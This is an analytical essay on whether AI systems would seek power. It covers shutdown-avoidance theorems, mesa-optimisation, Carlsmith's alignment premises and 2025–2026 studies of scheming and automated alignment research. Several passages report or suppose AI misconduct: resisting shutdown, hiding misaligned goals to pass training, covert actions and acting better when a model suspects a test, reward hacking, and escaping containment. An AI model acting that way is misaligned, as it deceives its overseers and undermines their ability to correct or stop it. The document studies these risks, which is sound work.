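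The definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where going north gives an agent a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3. North leads to every final destination that north-east does, and one more. Yet if the rewards are random, north is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

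### What training does to the count

The count treats every ordering as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that some orderings may be more likely than others in practice, and noted in their discussion that developers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Training might teach the robot to accept shutdown, or it might teach the robot to avoid it, perhaps because the robot earned rewards only while it was running. In the table below, training makes each ordering with shutdown on top *k* times as likely as each of the others. If there are *n* rooms, the chance that the robot avoids shutdown is *n*/(*n* + *k*).

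| Likelihood of each ordering with shutdown on top, compared with each other ordering | Chance of avoiding shutdown with 3 rooms | Chance with 1,000 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as likely | 97% | 99.99% |
| Equally likely | 75% | 99.9% |
| 10 times as likely | 23% | 99% |
| 100 times as likely | 3% | 91% |
| 10,000 times as likely | 0.03% | 9% |

Fairly modest training reverses the result when there are three rooms but barely matters when there are a thousand, and the real world offers an AI system far more possible futures than that. But the last column assumes that training has the same limited effect on each ordering however many rooms there are. If developers taught the robot to accept shutdown regardless of what else it could do, adding rooms would make no difference. The number of options therefore matters much less if a system has learned a general rule.

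### Systems that aren't optimal, and goals they learn

Real AI systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that systems can tend to seek power without being optimal. A way of making decisions is retargetable if rearranging its settings, such as which outcomes earn reward, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If a setting makes him choose death, swapping death with the cherry or with the apple produces a setting that makes him survive. Turner and Tadepalli proved that this guarantees at least twice as many settings that lead to survival as to death. In the robot example, the same theorem gives the full three-to-one ratio, while the original theorems guaranteed only a ratio of at least one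 to one.

Turner and Tadepalli also argued that better training methods are more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player collects keys, swords and other items from many rooms. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items will get it out. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room for a key if keys earn more than swords, and will leave to fetch a sword if swords earn more. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that once training can direct agents towards a wide range of real-world outcomes, most reward settings will produce agents that seek power.

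Their theorem answers the objection about optimality, but "seeking power" can mean very little in it. An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random survives two times in three, so it counts as tending to seek power even though it makes no effort to survive. Retargetability also concerns what a training method could produce, and doesn't predict what its users will ask for. Most addresses a driver could enter into a satnav are not her own, but it will still direct her home if she enters the right one.

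Another problem for the theorems is that a system may not learn to pursue the rewards used in its training. Turner himself raised this problem, though he had earlier drawn strong conclusions from the theorems in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He wrote there that most goals an agent might have conflict with ours, so the agent would very probably resist correction. He also put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he didn't base this on the theorems alone.

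Turner's essay from the same year, "Reward is not the optimization target", argued that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli cite the essay in a footnote, where they admit they use the term "reward function" somewhat loosely. If the essay is right, a theorem about most reward functions doesn't directly show what trained systems will want.

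Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bridge this gap. They considered every goal that would have made an agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit that training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

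Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a new situation where it could accept shutdown or carry on. Training had included none of the states it could now reach, so any rearrangement of the rewards for those states would fit its training just as well, and the swapping argument still works. If the agent can reach *n* states that it could keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is again three quarters for three such states.

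Shutdown is even less attractive in this model than in the robot example, because it gives a reward only once. If γ is 0.95, an agent that stays in another state forever receives a total discounted reward 20 times that state's reward for one step. It would stay there even if the reward for shutdown were ten times the state's one-step reward.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope others will relax or test. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from the goals that fit its training, which puts the agent in the "equally likely" row of the table. Training also can't have included the shutdown state, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that developers have trained to accept shutdown. It would be useful to know whether that training carried over to new situations.

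### Would power help, and would a system pursue it?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support the claim that the case for existential risk needs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims about things such as power:

- Goal realisation: they would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
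- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

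People would pick up Carlsmith's cheque because doing so is easy and wrongs nobody. Robbing a bank might be just as easy and pay just as well, but it would wrong somebody. An AI system that could take control of the world would have a reason to do so, but it would act on that reason only if it had no scruples about it or very weak ones. Thorstad seems right that the usefulness of power can't establish that its scruples would be absent or very weak.

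Carlsmith partly allowed for this point by restricting his claim to systems with faulty objectives. But Thorstad observes that objectives can be only slightly faulty. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. The argument requires systems that care far too little about whether they disempower people, or that care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern.

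Thorstad also objects that the theorems address the wrong question. He reads them as showing that a system already trying to take over would resist shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it would try to take over. This objection is partly unfair, because the theorems cover most goals, including harmless ones. A defender could also reply that a system that never wants people to switch it off won't be secure until nobody can switch it off.

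But this reply goes beyond what anyone has proved. A robot might avoid shutdown by hiding, which takes much less power than ruling the world. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

### Counting sheep

In one objection, Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the robot can choose between Dreamland, with nine states, and the hub, with three rooms. A Dreamland state has the highest reward in nine twelfths, or three quarters, of the orderings. The argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown would then also imply that most goals favour counting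 sheep for ever.

A defender of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then developers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it requires giving up the assumption that every rearrangement of rewards is equally plausible, which is what made it look as if few agents would choose shutdown.

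The objection is very strong against anyone who treats the three-quarters figure as a probability, because the figure depends on how the person building the model divides the world into states. It weakens Carlsmith's informal argument less, because a robot that wants to grow roses would find the garden useful but gets nothing out of Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad also asks why rearranged values should matter to an agent that doesn't have them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he places on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Garfinkel had made much the same point about aeroplane windows.

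Thorstad wouldn't harm the old lady because he has learned something like a general rule against harming people, which also covers crimes nobody listed for him. He expects the same of advanced AI. He thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

But a system might reach that conclusion without caring about it, just as Russell argued that it might understand our objections and ignore them. Thorstad reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right moral reasons. This is modest evidence, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do with real power. Both his confidence and his opponents' worries therefore depend on assumptions about training.

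### When power is a useful prediction

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts that most agents would seek power. By Thorstad's account, Gallow's formal work suggests that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that keep their options open. But disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent could also prefer to keep its options open without trying to make them as secure as possible. A student, for example, may choose a broad degree because it leads to many careers, without spending her life guarding against anything that could limit her choice. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI systems would seek power in a troubling sense without saying more about what those systems want.

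Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, discusses Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and partly defends the idea they criticise. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much, for example that an agent adds up separate rewards over time. In his more general model, the agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and it follows the plan with the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he assigns utilities at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of goals in advance.

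In this model, Tarsney finds that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. He also proves that power can't rank every set of options. For example, an agent might have to choose between owning a factory and owning a newspaper. Which gives it more power depends on whether it wants to make things or persuade people, so someone who knows nothing about its goals can't predict its choice.

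It is easier to predict that an agent will seek power if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have everything that a factory, a newspaper or anything else could give it. This reasoning also avoids the Dreamland problem, because it doesn't depend on counting states, and an agent that controlled everything could still count sheep if it wanted to.

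Even then, the agent might have better options than taking over. Suppose it would get 0.6 of what it wants by cooperating with people, all of it by taking over, and nothing if it tried and failed. An attempt would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 60% chance of success. If the agent also counted harm to people as a loss of 0.5, even certain success would be worth only 0.5, less than the 0.6 from cooperating, so it would never try. The danger depends both on the agent's chances of success and on how much weight it gives to the harm, the factor Thorstad emphasises.

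Tarsney's result is a problem for the rebuilt argument. In the classic argument, a decisive strategic advantage gives one system a good chance of nearly absolute power. If progress is gradual and many systems have similar abilities, each may have only a small chance of such power, which would make instrumental convergence less useful for predicting what any of them will do. Christiano's story suggests one answer, in which the systems cooperate until a crisis gives many of them a good chance at the same time. This is possible, but the theorems don't support it.

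### The missing premise about training

Turner and colleagues, and researchers who built on their work, have proved that in certain simplified worlds, more of an agent's possible goals or settings favour survival than favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Applying the results to real systems requires the further assumption that, in situations unlike those it was trained in, a system would be not much more likely to accept human control than if its goals had been picked at random.

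Ngo and colleagues argue that training might not help, and might even make things worse. If a system hid a misaligned goal by behaving well, it would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goal behind that behavior. This better explains how a misaligned goal could survive training than how the system acquired it.

Carlsmith also raises the possibility, close to Christiano's worry about influence-seeking, that few of the objectives that would lead a system to behave well in training involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake. But this is another argument from the number of possible goals, and Thorstad's old lady example is as good an answer to it as to the theorems. Carlsmith himself notes that the best-performing systems might be those that care about what their training rewards.

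Training might also reduce the danger by giving systems only short-term objectives, even if it didn't give them anything like human values. Carlsmith didn't think developers could rely on this, since a very capable system may be able to do a lot of harm even in a short time. Companies may also want long-term planners, such as Ngo's AI chief executive.

The rebuilt argument doesn't need anywhere near three quarters of AI systems to seek power, and critics of the theorems are right that nobody should expect that many to. If companies separately trained and deployed a thousand systems, and training failed on one in every hundred, about ten would seek power when they had the chance. The other 990 might be able to stop them, unless most of the systems shared a flaw, as in Christiano's story.

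## How well supported is the premise that alignment is hard?

Carlsmith's estimate accounts for the effect of training on power-seeking in its third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look at least superficially attractive to deploy. A system is safe in this sense if it has no faults in its objectives that would make it seek power in unintended ways on any input it meets after deployment. Carlsmith gave the premise a 40% chance, assuming that people can afford to build APS systems by 2070 and have strong incentives to do so.

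The comparison matters because alignment could be hard and the premise still false. Suppose building a safe AI office manager would take ten more years of research. If every unsafe one embezzled money during its trial week, nobody would buy one, and the premise would be false. If unsafe ones embezzled only after gaining control of several accounts, which never happens in a trial, companies could start using them at once, and the premise would be true.

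The premise also concerns practical PS-alignment, not full PS-alignment. A practically PS-aligned system may have dangerous tendencies that its circumstances never bring out, like the accounting software that never gets access to the bank account. Full PS-alignment is a very high standard, but it has limits. It doesn't have to hold if someone directly rewrites the system's network, just as a soldier's loyalty doesn't have to survive brain surgery. It also doesn't require the system to share its designers' values, since the system could shut down or ask for guidance in situations it wasn't built for.

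Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult with anything like current methods, but he gave the premise only a 40% probability because he found practical PS-alignment much harder to judge. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might go a long way if people also controlled what a system could do and where they used it. To deceive people successfully, a system must care about getting deployed, have enough to gain from deception, and escape notice while people are looking for it. If systems weren't deceptive, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and liability, regulation and fear for their own safety to deter developers. But people might be tempted to deploy a very profitable system if they overestimated their control over it, or if they knew the risk but feared losing to a competitor.

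Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the probability given to the third premise, that alignment is hard. With the other five probabilities fixed, every ten percentage points on this premise add about 1.3 points to the risk, which is 1.3% if the premise is given 10% and 11.6% if it is given 90%. This understates the effect, because the later probabilities assume that the third premise is true, and a reader who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will probably also expect more damage and a worse response to it. Raising the third premise to 90%, the fourth from 65% to 90% and the fifth from 40% to 60% gives a total of 24%.

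### Rewarding the wrong thing

Carlsmith divides practical PS-alignment into two tasks. Designers have to give a system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and keep it away from all other inputs. The better they do the first, the less they have to rely on the second.

Objectives can go wrong because designers reward a proxy, something that usually accompanies what they want but can occur without it. People have long had this problem when rewarding each other. Railway builders paid by the mile have a reason to lay unnecessary track, and when a government paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras. This is outer misalignment, and engineers can usually correct it in weak systems, as they could with the boat that circled for points.

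Alignment gets harder as systems become more capable, because they find solutions people wouldn't think of, which is also what makes them useful. Designers who can't predict a solution can't easily predict how it will satisfy the proxy without achieving the goal. Human approval is also a proxy, and it is a good one only while people understand what they are approving. Carlsmith thought human feedback might eventually be enough. But it would have to work without impossible amounts of supervision, cover consequences nobody had yet seen, leave systems no incentive to manipulate the people who gave it, and keep up with the most capable systems at a competitive cost.

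### Learning the wrong thing

Even a perfect reward leaves a second problem, inner misalignment. Carlsmith took his account of it mainly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimisation".

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible settings of a neural network for those that earn a high score. The network it finds may be an optimiser too, for example if it compares plans and picks the best. Such a network is called a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is what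 training uses to choose between networks, and the mesa-objective is what the network uses to choose between its own outputs.

If the network is as good as possible at pursuing its own objective, the relationship between the two is:

θ\* = the settings θ that maximise E[*O*_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the behaviour π that maximises E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)]

E is the expected value. The first line describes training, which scores only the network's behaviour, π_θ. The mesa-objective appears only in the second line, so training affects it only through behaviour. Two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave identically in training.

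Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns 1 point whenever it reaches a door in a maze. All the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things both earn 1,000 points in 1,000 mazes. They behave differently only in a maze with, say, a blue door and a red vase. If the designers add 50 mazes with blue doors and red vases, the agent that looks for red things earns 1,000 points out of 1,050, so training can favour the agent that looks for doors.

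So designers can fix this problem if they think of the right variation, but they can't think of everything. The system's influence on the world is especially hard to vary, because all training takes place before the system has any real influence. Carlsmith points out that gaining such influence is itself a change of circumstances, and that a sophisticated system might recognise it.

None of this shows that training tends to produce the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it often would, partly because many more objectives match the intended one only in training than match it everywhere. This argument also counts possibilities, so Garfinkel's point about open aeroplane windows applies to it too.

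Their better argument is that training may favour a substitute goal because it takes less computation to pursue. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than reacting to pain. Substitutes may also be simpler to represent. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a goal defined in terms of it would have been harder for them to represent than avoiding pain. Carlsmith adds a case from simulated evolution, in which trees protected agents from predators. The agents evolved such a strong attachment to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

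This argument is weaker for language models than for evolution. Hubinger and colleagues themselves noted that machine learning may differ, because a system's data can contain information about the intended objective. Early humans couldn't read about genes, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want. The network therefore probably already contains the concept that designers need, which makes it easier for training to use that concept but doesn't guarantee that it will.

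Better knowledge can also make an AI system behave worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans very well. If it learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning, although neither its goal nor its surroundings have changed. Tests run before it learned this would have revealed nothing wrong.

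Hubinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had a complete theory of when a network's objective would match the one in training, and that the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. Developers might also be able to prevent mesa-optimisers from arising, and so not need to align them. The paper therefore clearly explains how a well-rewarded system could end up with the wrong goal, but doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

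### Limits on goals, abilities and opportunities

Designers who can't choose a system's objectives precisely might still make them short-term, which would give the system less reason to seek power. But training on tasks with many successive steps seems likely to produce longer-term objectives. Carlsmith thought short-term objectives may still be easier to produce and check for than good values, because being short-term is a fairly crude property.

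Developers could also limit what a system can do. One that was skilled at cancer research but hopeless at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would be about as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous. But general systems have practical advantages. People carry a phone even though a separate torch and camera would work better, and a factory owner doesn't want to buy new robots whenever the product changes. Narrow systems can also be dangerous if they are good at hacking into computers and copying themselves. And a system that keeps learning after deployment may pick up abilities that nobody tested. Carlsmith thought the general weakness of this approach was that developers have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable, so a method that only works on weaker ones may soon be obsolete.

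The remaining approach is to control a system's circumstances, which is how people usually deal with one another. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob causes no trouble because he gets paid for his work, has no access to the company's bank account, and would probably get caught if he stole. But if he were a better hacker, he could get into the account, and if he were better at covering his tracks, the law wouldn't deter him. To control AI this way, people would need security that improved as fast as AI did, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

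Carlsmith thought some mixture of these methods might well work. Even methods that fail on the most capable systems could help people discover better ones. This is largely why his estimate isn't higher, since developers can combine several imperfect protections to achieve practical PS-alignment.

### Why AI might be harder to make safe than aeroplanes

Building a plane that flies safely is harder than building one that just flies, yet engineers have made flying very safe. Carlsmith gave three reasons to doubt that the same will happen with AI.

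- Poor understanding: engineers design a bridge part by part, using physical principles that let them predict how it will behave. Developers of AI choose a network because it scores well, often without knowing how it does so. Some researchers study the insides of these networks, but companies can train and sell bigger models without waiting for the results. Even a perfect account of the mechanism might not let people predict an agent that considered options they would never think of.
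- Adversarial behaviour: no plane tries to look safer than it is, but an AI system might be waiting to make a treacherous turn. If it deceives better than people detect deception, good test results say little about what it will do later.
- High stakes of error: a plane crash does limited damage, and engineers learn from it. A misaligned system that copies itself and gathers resources is more like an engineered virus that has escaped. A store for a virus that could kill almost everyone ought to withstand even a nuclear attack, which nobody asks of a bridge. Carlsmith found the safety records of high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities far from comforting.

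Of the three difficulties, only poor understanding makes training more likely to produce a bad objective. The other two make a bad objective harder to find and more dangerous to miss. They support the premise only if training produces bad objectives reasonably often, so they are no substitute for evidence about what training does.

### What experiments had found by 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, there was little direct evidence that alignment is hard. Two years later, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) still found the evidence uneven. It was strong for AI systems exploiting badly specified objectives, even in real use. For example, one healthcare system predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, so it rated Black patients as less sick than they were because less money had been spent on their care. Evidence of goal misgeneralisation was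 much weaker and came only from demonstrations, often with a crude difference between training and testing. Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. Language models had expressed a wish for power, but they might only have been imitating their training data.

By September 2025, researchers were testing more directly for the hidden misbehaviour that worried Carlsmith. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on what they call scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI and Apollo measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in models from several companies, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

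OpenAI then trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The rules required a model to take no covert actions, to report any it noticed, and to refuse a task and explain the problem if it couldn't obey them. The researchers tested the trained models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training, built by different people using different methods. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

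A thirtyfold reduction in covert actions that carries over to unfamiliar situations is good evidence that developers can train against deception. It is weaker evidence that they have removed the motive, because the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks. OpenAI also found that ordinary training for capability made models more aware of tests.

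A made-up example shows how much a model's ability to recognize tests could distort the results. Suppose a model acts covertly 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it suspects 40% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 12.4%. If training raises the share of tests it suspects to 98% and changes nothing else, the measured rate will fall to 1.4%, even though the model will still act covertly 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

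OpenAI didn't establish how much of the real improvement came about this way. On a separate set of conversations meant to resemble ordinary use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. This test used a different method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the researchers didn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. They reported no evidence that models then in use could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways.

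The most encouraging result came in August 2026 from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of other models, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery, and compliance with prompts designed to bypass safeguards. The agents found methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable.

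Anthropic measured a method's success by how much it closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. For deception, Anthropic reported that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the automated researchers' method and 68 with the human researchers'. The best methods also worked on tests that the automated researchers hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

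In a further trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. Published training methods for other models use a hundred to a thousand times as many examples for alignment. This counts quite directly against the premise, because if developers can remove faults with so little data and without losing capability, aligned systems may not be much harder to build than misaligned ones.

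But people could already name and measure these faults, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that the last result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. The automated researchers succeeded by improving a score, and the premise is mostly about faults that no score reveals. In another project, Anthropic had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. That task is closer to the hard part of alignment, in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

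*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how a plan to leave alignment to such agents could fail even if none of them were scheming. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so the agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people noticed. Developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't aligned. This weakens Carlsmith's hope that imperfect methods would lead to better ones, though the paper argues only that such a failure could happen and doesn't show that one has.

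After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It couldn't identify a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, which it tentatively credited to better training. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going beyond its permitted targets. Testing models one at a time may miss other problems, because Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

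The failed audits since 2023 show that misaligned systems can look good enough to release, although that doesn't make them power-seeking in the sense Carlsmith's premise requires. Evidence from the same period is weaker for the other half of the premise, that aligned systems are much harder to build, because developers have made large improvements with modest effort wherever they could measure the fault. A reader could reasonably keep Carlsmith's 40% estimate or move somewhat in either direction, but these results don't seem to justify 10% or 90%.

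### Slightly wrong or catastrophically wrong?

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often be somewhat misaligned, but doesn't think anyone has shown that they will be misaligned badly enough to disempower humanity. For example, suppose a system with the right values would count human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and a quick cure for cancer as a gain of 10. A slightly misaligned system might count them as 950 and 12, and it would still never accept disempowerment to get the cure. It would do so only if it counted disempowerment as a loss of less than 12, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or the cure as a gain of more than 950, which he calls rapid swamping.

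None of the familiar examples of misalignment comes close to this. An agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then did the same where they were scarce and destroyed the forest. Both were very simple systems. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as systems get more capable and train on a wider range of situations, as happens with people.

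Thorstad also cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have a consistently high level of moral understanding. By his account, this makes the models much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. The argument is close to Barnett's about GPT-4, and it makes the old examples of machines that take instructions too literally a poor guide to agents built on language models.

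There is some evidence against the expectation that alignment will get easier as AI systems become more capable. Hadshar describes an experiment in which more capable agents departed further from the intended goal when the reward was wrong, sometimes very suddenly. OpenAI doesn't expect scheming to diminish as models grow, and thinks more capable models will be better at it. However, Anthropic reported a fall in biased reasoning, which suggests the problem may shrink. None of these results measures how averse a system would be to disempowering people, which is the subject of Thorstad's objection.

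The main reply to Thorstad is that good behaviour in tests reveals little about a model's objectives. Like the two agents in the maze with red doors, a model whose objective is people's welfare and one whose objective is only to pass its tests could behave identically, for example by refusing to give anyone tumours. OpenAI says of its own results that training that eliminates scheming looks the same from outside as training that teaches a model to hide it.

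This is a good answer to anyone who treats a model's polite refusals as proof of safety. But it only removes evidence against catastrophic misalignment, without adding any for it. It also applies to bad behaviour. If conduct in tests reveals so little about objectives, a model that hides a mistake in a contrived exercise hasn't shown that it would sacrifice humanity's future to achieve a goal. Thorstad can therefore fairly ask his opponents why they expect the extreme values they fear, and they can fairly ask why he is confident that training will prevent them.

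Researchers could make progress on both questions if they could see why a system acts as well as what it does. The work with Apollo Research depended on reading the models' written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is legible and reflects their actual reasons. OpenAI warned that training that rewards or penalises the reasoning could make it less revealing, and that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways nobody can read.

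## If progress is gradual, why would failures not be corrected in time?

Gradual progress seems to give people many tries at alignment, whereas in the classic argument they get only one. Anyone who argues for existential risk without a sudden jump in AI capabilities therefore has to explain why years of visible failures wouldn't lead people to fix the problem. In 2021 Carlsmith could only argue about how people would respond, but there has been some evidence since July 2026.

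### The case for expecting correction

Garfinkel expected people to notice small failures before large ones. He told Lempel and colleagues that gradual progress would also give institutions some time to adapt. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he added that people presumably wouldn't plough ahead with systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

Shah was just as hopeful. He answered the complaint that machine-learning engineers tend to patch a fault until it stops showing and then move on. He thought they did this when little depended on the result. Companies deploy biased systems, for example, because they think the benefits outweigh the harm, not because they believe they have solved bias. Shah expected people to take a problem seriously once it was both very bad and clearly real. The long-term dangers of AI would be very bad, and though he thought they weren't yet clearly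 real, evidence should accumulate if they are.

Carlsmith accepted much of this. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, so companies have strong reasons to avoid such failures. He thought a frightening enough incident might lead to product recalls, new laws, or even global bans that would not be considered in calmer times. These measures and better alignment methods "could well be enough to avert catastrophe".

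### Why seeing a failure may not be enough

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean a visible but containable case of misaligned power-seeking in a weaker system. His examples are AI systems that try to lie to people, break out of contained environments, get unauthorised access to resources, or manipulate their own rewards. He expected people to see such cases if alignment is hard, and he thought the cases should make them very worried. But he considered it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots.

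One reason is that people can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. They may then settle for a patch, such as penalising a system for lying when this only teaches it which lies people can detect.

More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A weak system that misjudges its chances tries something and gets caught, while a more capable one sees that the attempt would fail and doesn't make it. If incidents become more common for three years and then rarer, people may conclude that their repairs worked, or that the early systems were too stupid to behave well, even if the newer ones are waiting for a better opportunity.

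Like Ngo, Carlsmith thought there might be almost no period of visible misbehaviour, since seeing why power is useful may take much the same understanding as seeing how to avoid getting caught. If so, steady progress in ability would not guarantee regular warnings.

A critic could fairly object that both many incidents and few incidents now count as bad news. A fall in incidents should reassure people if they can find out why it happened, for example by examining how a system reached its decisions, but it should reassure them much less if they can only count incidents.

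Delay can also make correction harder. A laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. Carlsmith thought that if a system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, stopping it might require something as extreme as shutting down the internet.

### Who pays for a careless deployment

Carlsmith found it plausible that all reasonably careful developers would at some point know that their best systems might seek power in realistic circumstances, and that companies would use them anyway. A company would get most of the benefit of using its system, while everyone would share the harm.

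Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a system that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. The release would therefore look profitable to the company even if it were legally liable for all the damage.

Competition adds to the pressure. If one company cuts its safety testing from six months to three, a rival that keeps testing for six may lose its customers, so it cuts too, and then the first has a reason to cut again. Researchers call what a company gives up to make its system safe an alignment tax. The higher the tax, the more likely the least careful companies are to end up with the most powerful systems.

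The people who decide whether to release a system would also suffer in a large enough disaster, which is an important difference from ordinary pollution. Carlsmith didn't think this would always stop them. People have risked death for glory, military victory and scientific discovery, and any single release might add only slightly to the danger. But he also pointed out that responsible developers may have better access to money and talent, and that whether such a race develops in a given industry is an empirical question.

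### Climate change, nuclear power and human cloning

Carlsmith's main example of a warning that failed is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The problem began to get attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later.

He also gave examples that point the other way. Nuclear accidents helped turn the United States and other countries so far away from nuclear power that he thought the reaction had plausibly done more harm than good. Countries have built and used fewer nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

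The differences between these cases help show which of them AI resembles. A reactor accident is sudden and everyone knows which plant caused it, whereas carbon emissions do their harm slowly and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Some technologies are also much harder to give up than others. Countries that stopped building reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and hardly anyone loses money or military advantage by not cloning people, but fossil fuels were much harder to replace.

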